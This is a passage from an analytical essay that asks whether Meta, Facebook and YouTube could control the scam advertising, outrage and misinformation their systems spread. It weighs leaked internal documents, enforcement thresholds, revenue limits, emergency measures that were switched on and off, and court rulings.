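These figures give a rough value for L, the owner's net loss from the harm. Even if Meta had to pay the full $1 billion in fines every year, L would be about minus $6 billion. By this calculation, Meta had no financial reason to stop the scams. The calculation leaves out losses from users who quit and honest advertisers who lose confidence, and Meta says it fights fraud partly because both groups dislike scams. But those losses would have to exceed $6 billion a year for stopping the scams to pay for itself.

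According to the same November 2024 document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more closely. A month earlier, executives had presented the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with a plan for what they called a moderate approach, concentrating on countries where Meta feared regulatory action soon. After the meeting, the executives in charge set targets to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

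A technical limit explains this plan poorly. Fraud filters don't work better in countries with stricter regulators, so a company limited only by its filters would have had no reason to sort countries this way. It might instead have started where the filters were most accurate or where victims were losing the most. A company with too few investigators might reasonably send them first to places where fines are likely, but the owner also decides how many investigators to employ.

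### What a 95% threshold implies

Reuters found that Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. Technical limits play a part here, because no model can tell every scammer from every honest business.

Scores are calibrated if they match the actual rates, so that about 70 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 70% are scammers. If Meta's scores are calibrated, banning all advertisers with a score of p wrongly bans a share 1 − p of them, which is 5 in 100 at 95%, 20 in 100 at 80%, and 50 in 100 at 50%.

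Suppose that 1,000 advertisers have scores spread evenly between 80% and 95%. Lowering the ban threshold from 95% to 80% would remove about 875 scammers and 125 honest businesses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm from banning an honest advertiser (H) and the harm from leaving a scammer in place (S). If an advertiser's probability of being a scammer is p, a ban does more good than harm when p × S is greater than (1 − p) × H. A threshold of p therefore makes sense if H is p ÷ (1 − p) times as large as S, which is 4 times at 80% and 19 times at 95%.

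Someone who sets the threshold at 95% to minimise total damage therefore treats one wrongful ban as equal in harm to leaving 19 scammers in business. That might be reasonable for misleading advertisements for cheap clothes, but it is much harder to defend for investment fraud, where a single advertiser can take people's savings. The accuracy of the scores is a technical matter, but somebody at Meta chose the threshold, and we can't tell from the 95% figure alone whether they were protecting honest businesses or revenue.

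All of these numbers depend on how well the scores are calibrated, which Reuters does not report. Scammers change their methods to look honest, so a score that was accurate in January may be too low by June. The case for a lower threshold would be stronger than these numbers imply if nearly all the advertisers scored at 95% were scammers, and weaker if only 70 in 100 were.

### Charging suspected scammers more

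Advertisers below the threshold could stay, but from 2024 a Meta policy called "penalty bids" made those its system judged likely scammers pay more to win the automated auctions for ad space. These advertisers would win less often, but Meta would earn more each time they won, which offset part of the lost revenue.

Critics see these penalty bids as a tax on fraud that Meta collects, and Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* concluded from the documents as a whole that "crime pays". But a graded penalty is also a sensible way to act on an uncertain score. Banning advertisers who are 70% likely to be scammers would shut out 30 honest businesses for every 100 advertisers banned, while a surcharge only makes their advertising more expensive. Meta said that testing found fewer scam reports and a slight fall in overall advertising revenue. If so, Meta accepted a small loss of revenue, and penalty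 bids on their own are weak evidence that it was protecting the money it makes from scams.

The rules on repeat offenders are harder to explain by uncertainty. Reuters found that a small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay on the platform. Each strike should make fraud more certain, however much the advertiser spends. A partial defence is that large accounts run more advertisements, so they collect more strikes at the same rate of violation. For example, 500 strikes in 100,000 advertisements is a rate of 0.5%, while 8 strikes in 20 is a rate of 40%. But a rule based on the rate of violations would have accounted for this without special treatment for big spenders.

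### The revenue guardrail

According to the most informative document, from February 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Reuters put this limit at about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote "Let's be cautious" and explained that the limit covered both scam advertisements and "benign" ones blocked by mistake.

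Meta's guardrail limited how much revenue the team could lose, so a dollar from a scammer used up as much of the allowance as a dollar from an honest shop. A company worried about accuracy would limit mistaken bans instead, for example by requiring that no more than 2% of banned advertisers be honest, and let the team remove as many scammers as it could within that limit. Even if the team had identified scammers with perfect accuracy, the guardrail would have stopped it at $135 million in lost revenue, which is under 4% of the $3.5 billion that higher-risk scam advertisements earned the company in six months.

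That comparison could make the guardrail look tighter than it was. When Meta removes an advertisement from an auction, the next-highest bidder pays for the space, so Meta loses less than the scammer would have paid. Reuters does not report whether the 0.15% was a net figure. If it was, the team could have removed considerably more than $135 million of scam advertising. Either way, the limit protected revenue from both sources.

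Meta's staff had also estimated the cost of a broader remedy, checking every advertiser's identity. They thought the company could introduce the check in less than six weeks in any country where it operates. They expected it to cost roughly $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8% of total revenue, from advertisers who would fail or refuse the check. On revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be almost $8 billion.

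The full $10 billion overstates the cost of control because part of the 4.8% is money from scammers, which the model already includes in L. The cost of verification therefore lies between $2 billion and $10 billion, depending on how many of the lost advertisers were honest. Verification wouldn't end scams, since criminals can use stolen or borrowed identities, but it was a working measure with a known cost that Meta declined to pay.

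### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure but declined to give it. Meta also told Platformer that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue, which leaves open a figure only slightly below the estimate. Stone said Meta made the estimate to check its planned anti-fraud spending, and that the spending then went ahead.

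Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. Meta had laid off staff, he said, but had since substantially increased the number who deal with scam advertising. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside higher-impact tools. Reuters had found that Meta balked at one vendor's price of at least $20 per advertiser, but Stone said the company rejected the vendor because its process took too long.

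He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had already removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. "We aggressively fight fraud and scams", he said, because users, legitimate advertisers and Meta itself don't want them. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports later figures from Meta of 159 million scam advertisements removed in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. Meta also wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026.

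Some of these answers deserve weight. The reply about the guardrail fits Meta's own targets, because cutting the scam share from 10.1% to 7.3% of revenue in a year means giving up, or replacing, far more than 0.15% of revenue. Either the limit was less strict than the manager's message suggests, or it applied to only one team while others made most of the cuts. Staff may well have overestimated the 10.1% too. But even if the true revenue from clearly fraudulent advertisements was only half of the $7 billion they estimated, it would still exceed the largest fines they expected by $2.5 billion.

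The figures on results are weaker evidence. The number of advertisements removed depends on both how many scammers submit and how many Meta catches. User reports can fall because people see fewer scams or because they have stopped reporting them. Users had some reason to stop. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports that users filed each week about fraudsters messaging them.

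The documents pass the hoop tests for choice, because the plan reached the chief executive and the company had measures that reduced scams, including a crackdown on fraudulent Chinese advertisers that it wound down in late 2024. The guardrail is close to smoking-gun evidence of choice, and the plan to sort countries by regulatory threat also supports that conclusion. Meta therefore tolerated a large part of its scam advertising in 2024 and 2025, in the sense that it could have ended that part at a cost it could bear. It could not necessarily have ended all of it, because organised criminals would have kept trying and the last scams would have cost far more to remove than the first.

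### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The other well-documented case concerns how Facebook ranked posts. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between people. In the Wall Street Journal in September 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described what followed, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before she left.

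The new system assigned points to each kind of interaction. A like earned one point, a reaction such as "Angry" or a reshare without added text earned five, and a long comment or a reshare with added text earned 30. The system then adjusted the total for how close the people involved were. Posts with more expected points ranked higher.

Facebook's researchers soon found that the change rewarded outrage. In internal memos, data scientists reported that it had unhealthy effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they posted. One party's social media team estimated that, because of the algorithm, the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

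Staff then proposed fixes, the most important of which was to weaken "downstream MSI", a part of the system that raised a post if people were likely to share or comment on it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In tests on civic and health information, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her notes, he doubted that the company could "go broad" and was open to testing, but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

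This is closer to conclusive evidence of tolerance than anything in the scam documents. Facebook had a fix, had tested it, and was using it in some categories. The person with final authority declined to use it more widely if engagement suffered. His stated condition concerned the size of the trade-off, not whether the fix worked.

Facebook said it made the 2018 change for users' benefit, because research suggested that contact with friends and family was better for people than passive viewing. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employs a team to find and reduce these problems. A spokesman added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. After Haugen's testimony to the Senate, Zuckerberg wrote that the company had made the change knowing people would spend less time on the platform,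 and asked whether a firm that put profit before people would do that.

His question raises a fair point, since the company expected to lose viewing time and went ahead with the change. But time spent and MSI are different measures, and the documents that Hagey and Horwitz describe show that people inside the company were already concerned about falling comments and reshares. A company can give up some viewing time to protect the kind of activity it thinks will keep people coming back.

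Refusing the fix doesn't prove bad motives either. Weakening downstream MSI would also have demoted harmless posts that spread through reshares, such as appeals for missing pets. If Zuckerberg believed that MSI measured something good for users, he may have thought that weakening it would hurt them too. His reasons matter for judging his conduct, but not for judging whether Facebook could have changed its feed. The episode also covers only one way of changing the feed, and nobody showed that using it everywhere would have made political life on Facebook calm.

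### Why companies claim both control and helplessness

What a company says publicly about its own abilities tends to change with the audience. It has reason to claim control when it addresses advertisers, who want their brands kept away from fraud and hatred, and regulators, who want assurance that it can police itself. In a lawsuit over harm, the same company gains by arguing that nobody could have prevented the harm.

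Courts and historians give more weight to statements against the speaker's interest. US federal evidence rules let a court hear some second-hand statements by an absent witness when they were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. By the same logic, a company is more believable when it tells investors its filters don't work than when it tells a judge who is about to rule on its liability.

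In the litigation over scam advertising on Facebook, each side claims what suits its case. MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) reports that users suing Meta over money they lost to fake advertisements told an appeals court that the company "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads". MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports Meta's reply that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task of preventing a user from ever being exposed to misleading content".

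Both statements can be true. Nobody can guarantee that no user will ever see a misleading advertisement, and Meta could still remove many more of them than it does. The words "impossible" and "ever" set a standard nobody could meet, so failing to meet it doesn't show that the company couldn't do much better. Most claims that platforms can't control a harm have this form, so it helps to ask what the next large reduction in that harm would cost.

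Meta has different incentives when it addresses investors. In its securities filings, it warns that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue" and may have a material effect in future. Investors can sue over misleading filings, so Meta has reason to be candid, and the admission is awkward for a company that says it does not want this money. But lawyers also fill such filings with warnings to protect the company if things go badly. The warning is decent evidence that enforcement costs Meta money, but it doesn't show how much.

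Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, gave a reassuring account of the company's algorithms in his March 2021 essay *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*. He answered critics who portrayed people as the playthings of manipulative algorithms, asking, "Have the machines really taken over?" He argued that people's own choices and Facebook's systems together determine what they see. He also called for companies to be frank about how their algorithms work and for "putting people, not machines, more firmly in charge".

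Clegg's essay is weak evidence that Facebook controlled its algorithms, because Facebook gained by claiming control. Regulators were considering new rules, and an admission that the company couldn't steer its own feed would have encouraged them. Stepanov's internal proposal is stronger evidence, since it shows that staff knew which setting to change. Clegg's description of the feed as a dance between the user and the algorithm could also suggest that users are partly responsible for a bad feed, even though they had no access to the weights.

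In October 2021, Haugen told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook's leaders knew how to make its products safer but would not make the necessary changes because they had put profits before people. She had worked on misinformation and counter-espionage at the company and had its internal documents. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives.

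That reply weakens her testimony about motives but has little effect on her testimony about what she saw. She told the senators that her counter-espionage team could handle only about a third of the cases it knew about. Her account suggests that the team was understaffed by choice, since a company with Facebook's profits could have hired more people. Whistleblowers also have interests, including a wish to justify breaking their employer's rules, so the documents Haugen brought are stronger evidence than her summary of them.

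### Agency laundering

Claims of helplessness sometimes serve to avoid moral scrutiny as well as to win lawsuits. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe how people launder their agency, much as criminals launder money to hide its source. They hand a task to a technology or process and let it obscure their own moral responsibility, so that others do not demand an explanation when the result is bad.

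One of their cases is Facebook's automated advertising categories. In 2017 reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that advertisers could target people whom the system had grouped under labels such as "Jew hater". The software had built these groups from words that users typed into their profiles. Facebook removed the groups and said it had never intended or anticipated this use. That may be true, but Facebook had decided to let software create categories and offer them for sale without human review.

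Rubel and his colleagues distinguish laundering from the "responsibility gap", an older idea in the philosophy of technology. A responsibility gap occurs when a learning machine does something that nobody could have foreseen or controlled, so it would be unfair to blame anyone. In laundering, somebody is responsible, but the use of the machine hides this. The two look much alike from outside, and the owner benefits if people mistake laundering for a gap.

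If companies often blame algorithms for their own decisions, many public claims of lost control come from owners who still had it. A forecaster who takes those claims at face value will overestimate how often algorithms escape their owners' control. Dismissing every such claim isn't safe either, because an owner who really cannot correct a system will use the same words. Telling the cases apart requires finding out who set the system up and what they could have changed.

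### The New Mexico verdict

On 25 September 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its leaders were misleading. (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) counts 34 separate questions to the jury.) The statements date from 2010 to 2021 and concern privacy, misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook enforced its rules equally. New Mexico had sued the company in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook users through another firm's app. IBTimes Australia's *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico* reports that the jury found the state had not proved its claims about the removal of harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19.

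The penalty came from multiplying each misleading statement by the number of people who might have seen it. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) reports 43,899,720 wilful violations, which comes to about $219.5 billion at the legal maximum of $5,000 each. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced the total to $25 billion, or roughly $570 a violation, with 15% annual interest until Meta pays.

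Meta says it will win on appeal, and it has a serious argument about the sum. Its lawyers point out that the jury never found that any particular New Mexican had seen the statements or suffered from them. In CNA's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, the law professor Peter Ormerod calls this the judgment's most vulnerable point on appeal, and Eric Goldman, also a law professor, suspects duplicate counting. A third law professor, Daryl Lim, cautions that the size of the penalty alone doesn't mean a higher court will overturn it, since state law allows a penalty for each wilful violation. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the case an attempt to impose "a tax on speech" and said, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion in Facebook privacy case* (2026), that the ruling makes it "all but impossible to do business" in the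 state. Nearly every other state had settled its claims in August. Mahoney's "impossible" again refers to cost, and if Meta continues to do business in New Mexico, that will be evidence against his claim.

If Meta gets the penalty reduced on appeal, the jury's findings about the statements would still stand unless the company also overturns the verdict. Those findings mostly concern claims of control. "Facebook promised users that they (the users) controlled their data. This was false," Mathew wrote. The record is therefore good reason to discount a company's public assurances that it has a problem under control.

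The verdict doesn't settle whether Facebook could have kept its promises. The state alleged that the company tolerated hate speech and other harmful content when this helped its profits, which would mean it chose to allow the harm. But its statements would have been equally misleading if it couldn't police outside apps and hid this. The jury had to decide whether the statements deceived people, and they could have been deceptive under either explanation.

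### What the documents leave out

Someone chose to make each document discussed here public. Leakers take documents that alarm them, and plaintiffs' lawyers look for ones that will persuade a jury. Stone's complaint about a "selective view" is therefore fair in principle, although Meta could correct that view by publishing the rest.

Because leakers choose what to release, a leak is nearly useless for estimating how often executives put revenue first. The leaker may have passed over a thousand memos in which they did the opposite. Selection matters less for a single document that records a clear decision, because the decision happened whatever else is in the archive. But if one memo in 10,000 at a well-run firm contains a line that looks damning out of context, an archive of 100,000 will hold about ten of them, so a careless phrase from a middle manager is weak evidence. A budget limit that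 a team worked under for six months is much stronger evidence, because it is unlikely to turn up by accident.

Staff estimates can also be wrong, sometimes because the staff have an interest in the result. A safety team that wants a bigger budget has reason to overstate the problem and understate the cost of fixing it, while a finance team has reason to do the opposite. The 10.1% projection, the $2 billion cost of verification and the claim that Meta could introduce it in six weeks are all internal forecasts that nobody outside the company has checked. Internal plans can mislead too, because a company may not carry them out. Reuters reported that one strategy document included a plan to announce verification for all advertisers, but Meta postponed the plan and then cancelled it without recording why.

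The Straits Times' *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California found that Meta had destroyed data, or let it be erased, in a case brought by the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest over scam advertisements that used his image. The judge called this gross negligence but did not find that Meta had intended harm. Forrest's lawyers wanted to use the data to show how Meta's tools had changed the advertisements. Such data could show whether Meta or the scammers were responsible for the result.

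## Measures the owner switched on and off

Documents show what people inside a company believed they could do. That belief is tested when the owner applies a measure and later withdraws it, and someone tracks the harm at each stage. If the harm falls when the measure starts and returns when it ends, the owner was able to reduce it, whatever its lawyers or press office said at the time.

### Why the return of a harm matters

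Doctors use the same reasoning when they stop a drug to see whether the symptoms come back. Improvement during treatment alone is weaker evidence that the drug works, because people often get better anyway. Platform harms can also fade by themselves, for instance when an election ends. A full reversal would be a coincidence only if the harm happened, for unrelated reasons, to fall at about the time the measure began and rise at about the time it ended.

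Suppose a working measure visibly reduces a harm 90% of the time, and the harm returns in 80% of those cases after the owner withdraws the measure. Suppose also that a harm the owner can't influence has a 20% chance of falling in the same period and then a 20% chance of rising. An observer who starts at even odds that the measure works should raise that probability to 82% after seeing the fall, and to 95% after seeing the return as well.

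The timing weakens this evidence, because companies tend to act when a harm is at its worst and relax when things are calm, and a harm at its peak will probably fall whatever anyone does. If the chances of an unaided fall and an unaided rise are both 50%, the 95% drops to 74%.

A harm may also return because scammers and propagandists have learned to get round a measure. In that case, the harm should start to climb while the measure is still in force, so the order of events helps to rule this explanation out.

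Even a clean reversal proves only that the owner could achieve that reduction at some finite sacrifice. Whether the owner tolerated the harm or would have had to sacrifice too much to stop it still depends on how large that sacrifice was.

### Meta's Chinese advertisers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies use them to advertise to people abroad. In 2024 this advertising brought Meta $18.4 billion, more than a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of that money came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to internal documents in the Reuters series reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes.

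Meta set up a team to deal with the problem and gave it stronger enforcement tools. In the second half of 2024 the banned share fell from 19% to 9%. Meta then asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document from late that year. It disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had done well in internal tests. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%, reversing about seven points of the ten-point drop.

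On 2024 revenue, ten points are worth about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total. That is much more than the 0.15% of revenue that one enforcement team was allowed to sacrifice in early 2025, but Meta could plainly bear it. Nearly all of it was income from the banned advertisements, so it counts towards L and not towards the cost of control. Reuters gives no figure for the team's budget or for any honest business the team turned away.

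In 2023 Meta also stopped verifying new Chinese advertising agencies because of the "high harm" they caused. It lifted the freeze after the 2024 pivot to "unlock" revenue, and Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, reports that 4,000 agencies were readmitted. The newly verified agencies brought in advertising worth $240 million a year, half of which broke Meta's rules. Meta then reinstated the freeze.

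Meta disputes that it retreated. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company had always meant the team to be temporary and Zuckerberg had not ordered its disbanding. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told the teams working on scams and other serious harms to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Lazarus reports that Stone also said these teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud, and he again pointed to the fall in user reports.

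Meta's results may well have improved worldwide while they got worse for China, but its February 2025 plan for China does not look like redoubled effort. Managers stopped trying to bring Chinese advertisements into line with those from the rest of the world, and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone later explained this as a decision to concentrate on the most dangerous harms worldwide. Even on that account, someone with authority moved resources away from work that had just halved the problem. Who gave the order matters for judging Zuckerberg, but Meta could reduce the harm whoever gave it.

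The better objection is that the scammers adapted, so the 9% would not have lasted even if the team had stayed. Some evidence supports this. Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta had hired, described an industry of Chinese specialists who disguise banned advertisements and exploit gaps in enforcement. In May 2025 Meta staff predicted that if the company closed a few accounts, advertisers would move to others, and concluded, "It's likely the revenue will return."

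The published record has only three readings, with no monthly figures between them, so it can't rule out that advertisers adapted. Still, Reuters found that new Chinese agencies flooded the platforms with banned advertisements within months of the crackdown, after Meta had let such agencies back in. The staff made their prediction alongside a plan to close accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of a sample of $28 million in harmful advertising a month. Leaving open the accounts behind the other 90% made it easy for advertisers to move. A colleague had ruled out punishing the big partners who controlled most of the harmful advertising because "the revenue impact is too high".

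Because these figures are shares, they fall when honest Chinese retailers spend more on advertising and rise when they spend less, even if the amount of fraud stays the same. Changes in honest spending could account for a point or two. To explain the whole drop from 19% to 9%, honest spending would have had to more than double in about half a year, and to explain the whole rise to 16%, it would then have had to fall by almost half.

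There is only poor evidence that Meta could not have removed the remaining 9%. The team worked for about six months, and the company shelved further measures that had tested well. Meta also kept its special protections for the large Chinese agencies, whose suspect advertisements stayed up until a person had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. If 10.1% of Meta's total revenue and 19% of its Chinese revenue came from prohibited advertising, then the figure for the rest of the world was also about 9%. The team had been aiming for parity with the rest of the world, so the 9% shows that it had roughly reached its target, not that its tools could do no more.

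Some of the 9% would surely have survived a longer campaign, though nobody outside Meta can say how much. Propellerfish thought Meta could not closely police a system in which agencies resold accounts to smaller agencies. But Meta had chosen that system, and the consultants found TikTok stricter and said that Google required thorough identity checks. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, told Lazarus that "there are ways to make it lower", for instance by dropping the partners with the worst records.

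### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Before the November 2020 US election, Facebook prepared 63 temporary measures to slow the spread of false and violent material. Staff called them "break glass" measures, after the instruction on a fire alarm. The fullest account is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a leaked draft by staff of the January 6th Select Committee, the congressional inquiry into the attack. It draws on documents from Facebook and describes 12 of the measures. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024), Jackson complains that the full list remains private. He has an interest in the matter because he helped write the draft.

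One measure used what Facebook called proportional demotion. If a model estimated a 5% chance that a post incited violence, the feed reduced the post's distribution by 5%, and a 60% chance meant a 60% reduction, so Facebook didn't have to choose a single threshold for demoting posts. Facebook switched several of these measures on and off twice.

| Measure | On | Off | On again | Off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
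| Demote posts in proportion to the chance that they incite violence | 26 October | 3 December | After 6 January | 25 January |
| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for new claims | 30 January |
| Demote users who repeatedly share false stories | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | 29 January |
| Demote low-quality news publishers and boost good ones | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |
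| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | Not withdrawn | | |

By early December the company's measure of violent incitement had returned to its pre-election level, and Facebook withdrew at least 34 of the 63 measures. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked it to keep them until Georgia's runoff elections on 5 January, but Facebook's leaders believed the measures were for national emergencies. Staff also switched off three measures too early by mistake, and the company left them off because the lapse was "not likely to be obvious" and restoring them wasn't "worth the risk". After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook restored many of the measures within days.

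Facebook could clearly control these measures, often in steps of 75%, 50% and 25%. It is less clear how much harm they prevented. Violent posts had surged after the vote, so the measures started near a peak, and tempers might have cooled by December without them. The violence in January had causes far outside Facebook. What happened after Facebook reversed the measures is therefore weak evidence of their effect.

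The record includes unusually exact figures on how one measure, a limit on how many people a user could invite to a group each day, affected use of the platform. Facebook dropped the limit on 16 December, restored it after the attack, and dropped it again after its growth team "urgently" asked in February for an end to all such restrictions on groups. An internal assessment found that lower limits cut confirmed invitations by 16% to 29%, the number of people joining groups by 3% to 5%, and daily active groups by 1% to 2%. It found no statistically significant effect on the outcomes the company cared about most.

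This finding partly excuses the company, which was giving up growth for a benefit it could not detect. But averages are a poor way to detect rare disasters. According to the same assessment, the limit held back 400 people in the first large "Stop the Steal" group on 4 November and 250 the next day. That group reached about 360,000 members in less than a day before Facebook removed it, and its successors grew quickly too. In those groups, 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations.

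Facebook's systems could not detect whether a group was harmful in its first two weeks, so the company left every new group out of its recommendations. This also affected harmless groups such as gardening clubs, but it shows that an owner who can't detect a harm precisely may still be able to control it.

According to the draft, fear of angering Republican politicians explained Facebook's failures better than the pursuit of engagement did. Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, said that a ban on denying the election result would have silenced a large part of the American right. Using a control can do a company political as well as financial harm, and the company may sincerely judge that harm too great to accept, but the control still works.

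### The view from outside

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (*Science*, 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used Meta's data on how often users viewed links on Facebook. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades outlets for accuracy. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower, in relative terms, than in the rest of the surrounding year. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Facebook went back to its earlier algorithm in March.

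This is the pattern we would expect if the measures worked, and the people who reported it have no stake in Facebook's reputation. But the changes in the share of untrustworthy views do not line up neatly with the dates when Facebook withdrew measures. Its main demotion of low-quality news publishers was off from 10 December to 13 January, in the middle of the period when the share was low, and ended for good three weeks before the share rose again. Other measures stayed in force, and the timing of most of the 63 is unknown, so the study supports the claim that the measures worked as a package but does not show which ones were effective. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of false stories about the election may have hidden some of the effect.

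Bagchi and colleagues criticized an experiment that ran on Facebook from September to December 2020 and compared the ordinary feed with a chronological one. In the published results, people with the ordinary feed saw a 40.9% smaller share of untrustworthy content. Bagchi and colleagues argued that this feed was not the ordinary one, because Facebook had changed it during the experiment, and that much of the difference might come from the emergency measures.

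The researchers who ran the experiment replied, according to Courthouse News, that they had always compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time. They agreed that readers should not extend the results to other periods, but said their main conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the measures. An independent observer of the project recalled that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The critics' *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* goes further, objecting that none of the project's original papers explicitly mentioned the measures.

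This dispute is over what the experiment shows about Facebook's normal feed. Neither side denies that Facebook changed the feed or that the change could affect what people saw, which is what matters for control. David Lazer, a member of the experiment's wider research project, told Northeastern University that the measures "had pretty dramatic effects", although so many changed at once that nobody could say which mattered.

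Lazer also described a gap in these measures. Facebook would temporarily reduce the visibility of a page that shared misinformation but did nothing to an ordinary user who shared the same story, so the sharing shifted to users. A measure can work on the route it covers while the harm moves to another, so a fall in one measurement may overstate the owner's control.

### YouTube's borderline videos

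YouTube never announced that it had withdrawn its best-known correction, so this case is not a full reversal. In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as claims that the earth is flat or that a miracle cure works. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them by searching or subscribing to the channels. In December YouTube reported that more than 30 changes had cut by an average of 70% the time Americans spent watching these videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to.

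The 70% cut applies only to viewing that came through such recommendations. If they accounted for a third of all viewing of borderline videos, the cut would reduce the total by about 23%. YouTube defined "borderline" and made the measurement itself, and it published no data that would let others repeat the calculation.

Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid made the most direct outside check in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020). They trained software to recognise conspiracy videos and collected the recommendations YouTube showed beside videos from more than a thousand popular news and information channels. Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell steeply in the months after YouTube announced the change, reached a low in May 2019, and then climbed. By early 2020 they were still about 40% less common than at the time of the announcement.

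The researchers' 40% counts recommendations and the company's 70% counts viewing time, so the first does not refute the second. The researchers also collected their data without logging in, so they saw none of the personal recommendations that regular viewers get. Both figures show a large fall soon after YouTube acted, which is good evidence that it had some control. The partial return is harder to interpret. Video makers may have adapted, YouTube may have relaxed its measures, or new conspiracy theories may have appeared that its filters did not yet recognise. If YouTube kept its measures in force throughout, the return would suggest that they become less effective with use.

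Later evidence is more favorable to YouTube. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked the browsing of a sample of Americans in 2020 and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2023. Most viewers of extremist channels already held resentful views about race and gender, and they tended to arrive by subscription or from links on other sites. YouTube seldom recommended such channels to anyone else. The study has no data from before 2019, so it can't show whether the change made a difference or recommendations had never mattered much.

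The January 6th Select Committee's staff were more skeptical, describing the reduction as something YouTube "claims". They pointed out that YouTube still tolerated borderline videos and did not ban false claims of election fraud until 9 December 2020. Even then, it left up older videos making those claims, and people shared them on other sites. YouTube could have removed those videos by changing its rules, so the fact that they stayed up is not evidence of what its recommendation software could do.

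### What reversals cannot show

None of these measures provides evidence over many years. Meta's team in China worked for about half a year, and most of Facebook's emergency measures lasted for weeks. Holding a harm down for six months shows only that an owner can do so for that long, against opponents who have barely had time to respond. It might get harder as they learn, or easier as the company's tools improve. The outside data on YouTube cover about 15 months, the longest period among the three cases, and contain the clearest sign of erosion.

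Companies also publish little about the drawbacks of these measures. Facebook's figures on group invitations became public only because congressional staff obtained them and somebody leaked the draft. YouTube has not said how much viewing it lost overall, and Reuters could not report how many honest Chinese advertisers Meta's team turned away. Outsiders can therefore tell that a measure worked and that the owner stopped using it, but have to guess whether the drawbacks were trivial or serious.

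The record of reversals also over-represents harms that owners could control, because a harm can visibly return after a measure is withdrawn only if the measure had visibly reduced it. *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) found that Facebook removed some antivaccine posts during the pandemic, along with some that favoured vaccines, but overall engagement with antivaccine content did not fall. This case is more likely to show a limit on control than the Chinese or election cases, although Facebook had not tried every measure open to it.

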